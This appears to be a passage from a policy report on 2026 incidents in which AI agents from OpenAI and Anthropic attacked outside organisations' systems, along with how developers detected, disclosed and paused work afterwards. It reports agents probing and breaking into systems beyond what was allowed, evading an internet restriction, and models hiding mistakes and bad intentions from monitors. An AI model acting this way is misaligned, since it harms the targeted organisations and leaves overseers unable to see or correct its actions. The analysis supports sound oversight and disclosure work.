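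| Agents tried to find weaknesses in three public data providers' systems, 25 May to 21 June | The research laboratory Transluce found traces in public records | Transluce | None of the attempts succeeded; Transluce linked two to OpenAI's agents |
| Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in British government tests, 25 to 28 July | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests | The institute | Members of the public prevented harm |
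| Models told later copies of themselves to hide mistakes during the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | An OpenAI monitor, six weeks later | OpenAI | OpenAI changed how it graded the model |

These aren't all of the year's incidents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says that 2026 brought the first serious but containable real-world losses of control, and that they involved all the leading AI companies.

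### Deadlines would have saved little time

OpenAI took weeks to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, then disclosed the link a day later. The agents first reached the open internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed problematic behaviour around the same time, but nobody escalated it effectively. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, 55 days after the agents first got online. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack without knowing whose model was responsible.

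If California's law had applied from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report. It published its first statement on 21 July, well within New York's 72-hour limit too, so a shorter deadline counted from discovery would have changed nothing. New York's law might have started the clock earlier, but only if what staff saw in May, before the agents attacked Hugging Face, had been enough to support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred.

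OpenAI has since tried to shorten its response time. Its staff must now pause any suspicious activity that they can't explain within 30 minutes. OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim would be more convincing if somebody else had tested it, but a day's warning would have mattered, since the attack lasted only about two days.

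Monitoring also has to cover enough of what the agents do. The system that caught GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden mistakes examined 20 percent of the training samples. At that rate, it has a one in five chance of examining a problem that occurs in only one sample, and an 89 percent chance of examining at least one instance of a problem that occurs in ten independent samples. The mistakes recurred often and still went unnoticed for six weeks, so coverage probably wasn't the only weakness.

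The British tests show how easily a small check can miss unsanctioned actions. Ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 percent, contained them. An evaluator who did only ten similar runs would have a roughly 43 percent chance of seeing none. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so these figures don't measure how often the public versions misbehave. They are still unusually useful, because Lemieux and Abouzeid found no other report on the real-world incidents that included the number of runs that had gone well.

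Penalising a model for misbehaviour that monitors find can make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Developers often look for misbehaviour in the reasoning that models write down as they work. In one experiment that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, researchers penalised a model during training for bad intentions in its written reasoning, and the model stopped writing them down but kept misbehaving. A developer that used every finding to correct its model in this way might detect fewer incidents each month even if the number that occurred had not fallen.

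### One disclosure led a rival to look

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and disclosed them nine days after the announcement. The faulty evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

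Anthropic's search of its records is the clearest benefit of disclosure in 2026. The company already had the records but hadn't searched them for this problem, and a confidential report to California would probably not have prompted it to. The search also suggests that the companies had similar weaknesses, which strengthens the case for sharing reports across the industry.

Anthropic's first account left out a fourth incident, which its search had missed and which it disclosed on 9 September. On 30 July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards letting them carry on, but it never changed its account of which models had acted.

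Early reports are therefore more reliable about what happened than about the cause. Both American laws let developers amend a report but don't require them to. A rule could require the basic facts within three days and an explanation a month or two later. OpenAI roughly followed that pattern, publishing its first statement on 21 July and its full account on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their independent investigation.

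### Incidents that nobody disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to look for and how to describe it. Transluce used public records instead and found attempts of this kind from March, and possibly from November 2025. Until then, the earliest known attempts were from May, and no developer had disclosed anything as early as March. OpenAI later said it was notifying dozens of outside organisations and that reviewing its agents' activity would take months.

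Some of these organisations may therefore have waited months to learn that an agent had probed their systems. OpenAI may not have known either, so this wasn't necessarily deliberate concealment. But the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the published number.

The amount of activity makes this worse. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. Flagged records make up one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million records, of which people read at most about one in a million. Automated monitors can do much of this work well, but a developer that relies on them will report only the kinds of incident the monitors can detect.

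### The pauses and how they ended

Both companies stopped some of their work in the months after the July disclosures, and OpenAI did so more than once.

| Developer | What it paused | What is known about the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of one kind | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
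| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | Anthropic moved the start to January |

OpenAI gives the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI acted within days of the September incident, much faster than it had responded to the warning signs in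 May.

Outsiders can't easily tell when a pause like this has ended. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday in November. OpenAI was clearly still using agents heavily, but those agents might have been running on older models that the pause didn't cover. A rival would need someone inside the company to know whether the pause had ended.

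### Did disclosure cause the pauses?

OpenAI's behaviour before July is some evidence that it did. Staff saw problems in late May, and evaluations resumed after a partial fix. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt a service that its agents had used to exchange messages, and evaluations resumed again. The company stopped training for two weeks only after a victim went public.

But the July break-in was also much more serious than anything OpenAI had noticed before, and the company might have paused after discovering it even if nobody else had known. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). That would have given OpenAI reason to strengthen its controls regardless of what happened at Hugging Face.

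The evidence that one company's pause led another to slow down is weaker. Anthropic halted the type of test in which its own models had misbehaved, which looks more like a fix for its own problem than a response to OpenAI's restraint. It also launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's wider pause. Neither company held back these products to match OpenAI, but the models must have been largely finished by then, so the launches don't show whether either company slowed its next round of training.

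Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. If each company pauses when it finds a fault in its own systems, several may pause around the same time without responding to one another. Shared faults and a new fear of what agents could do might explain the cluster of pauses better than cooperation does.

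The developers had not agreed to pause together, so they had no agreement to break. OpenAI kept its word when it resumed training in August, because it had announced only a temporary stop. The 2026 pauses therefore can't show whether developers would keep an agreement when a rival was gaining on them.

In February, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Whether Anthropic pauses therefore depends partly on what it believes about its rivals' progress, and news that a competitor has caught up could remove the commitment just when the race is closest. Anthropic still voluntarily paused some work in August and delayed a training run in November, though the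 old pledge might have required larger steps.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like its employees have, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right without committing xAI to do the same.

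An evaluator with this access in May might have recognised the warning signs at OpenAI, or at least asked why nobody was following them up. But rivals would benefit only if the evaluator could share the findings with them. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. Such an evaluator shortens the detection lag but leaves the developer to decide how to respond.

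METR's work in 2026 shows how useful outside access can be. After the break-in, OpenAI let investigators read its agents' records, and they found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR also estimates that AI systems used inside Anthropic are probably helping it improve its models at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Rivals would find it hard to learn this from released products alone.

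These were separate investigations and reports, a narrower arrangement than permanent access. In November, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that companies still disclosed only voluntarily and sporadically how far they had handed research over to AI, and that each used its own measures. For example, Anthropic estimates how much of its research Claude leads, while OpenAI compares the hours worked by agents and people. Nobody can tell from these figures which company is further ahead. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a common standard for what companies report.

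Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies could start by publishing who can stop a dangerous project and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. Companies would also publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. This would reveal much less to rivals than an account of a model's capabilities, so a company could do it without waiting for the others. If the time to build kept shrinking and the time to check didn't, outsiders would see that the company was losing its ability to respond.

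### The accord and the incident channel

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). More of the leading developers have signed the accord than have promised to embed evaluators, but it has no legal force. An auditor could discover problems before the public does but, as with embedded evaluators, the effect on the race would depend on who heard the findings and what happened to a company that ignored them.

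Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for exchanging information with China about AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue on advanced AI. Axios reported the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other, because a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating an accident as a deliberate attack. It would do little to reveal a secret training programme, since a government running one wouldn't announce it.

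The channel also depends on what each government knows. If a Californian developer's agents attacked a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, SB 53 might not require the developer to tell anyone. The US government could then learn of the attack from the Chinese government, just as OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it.
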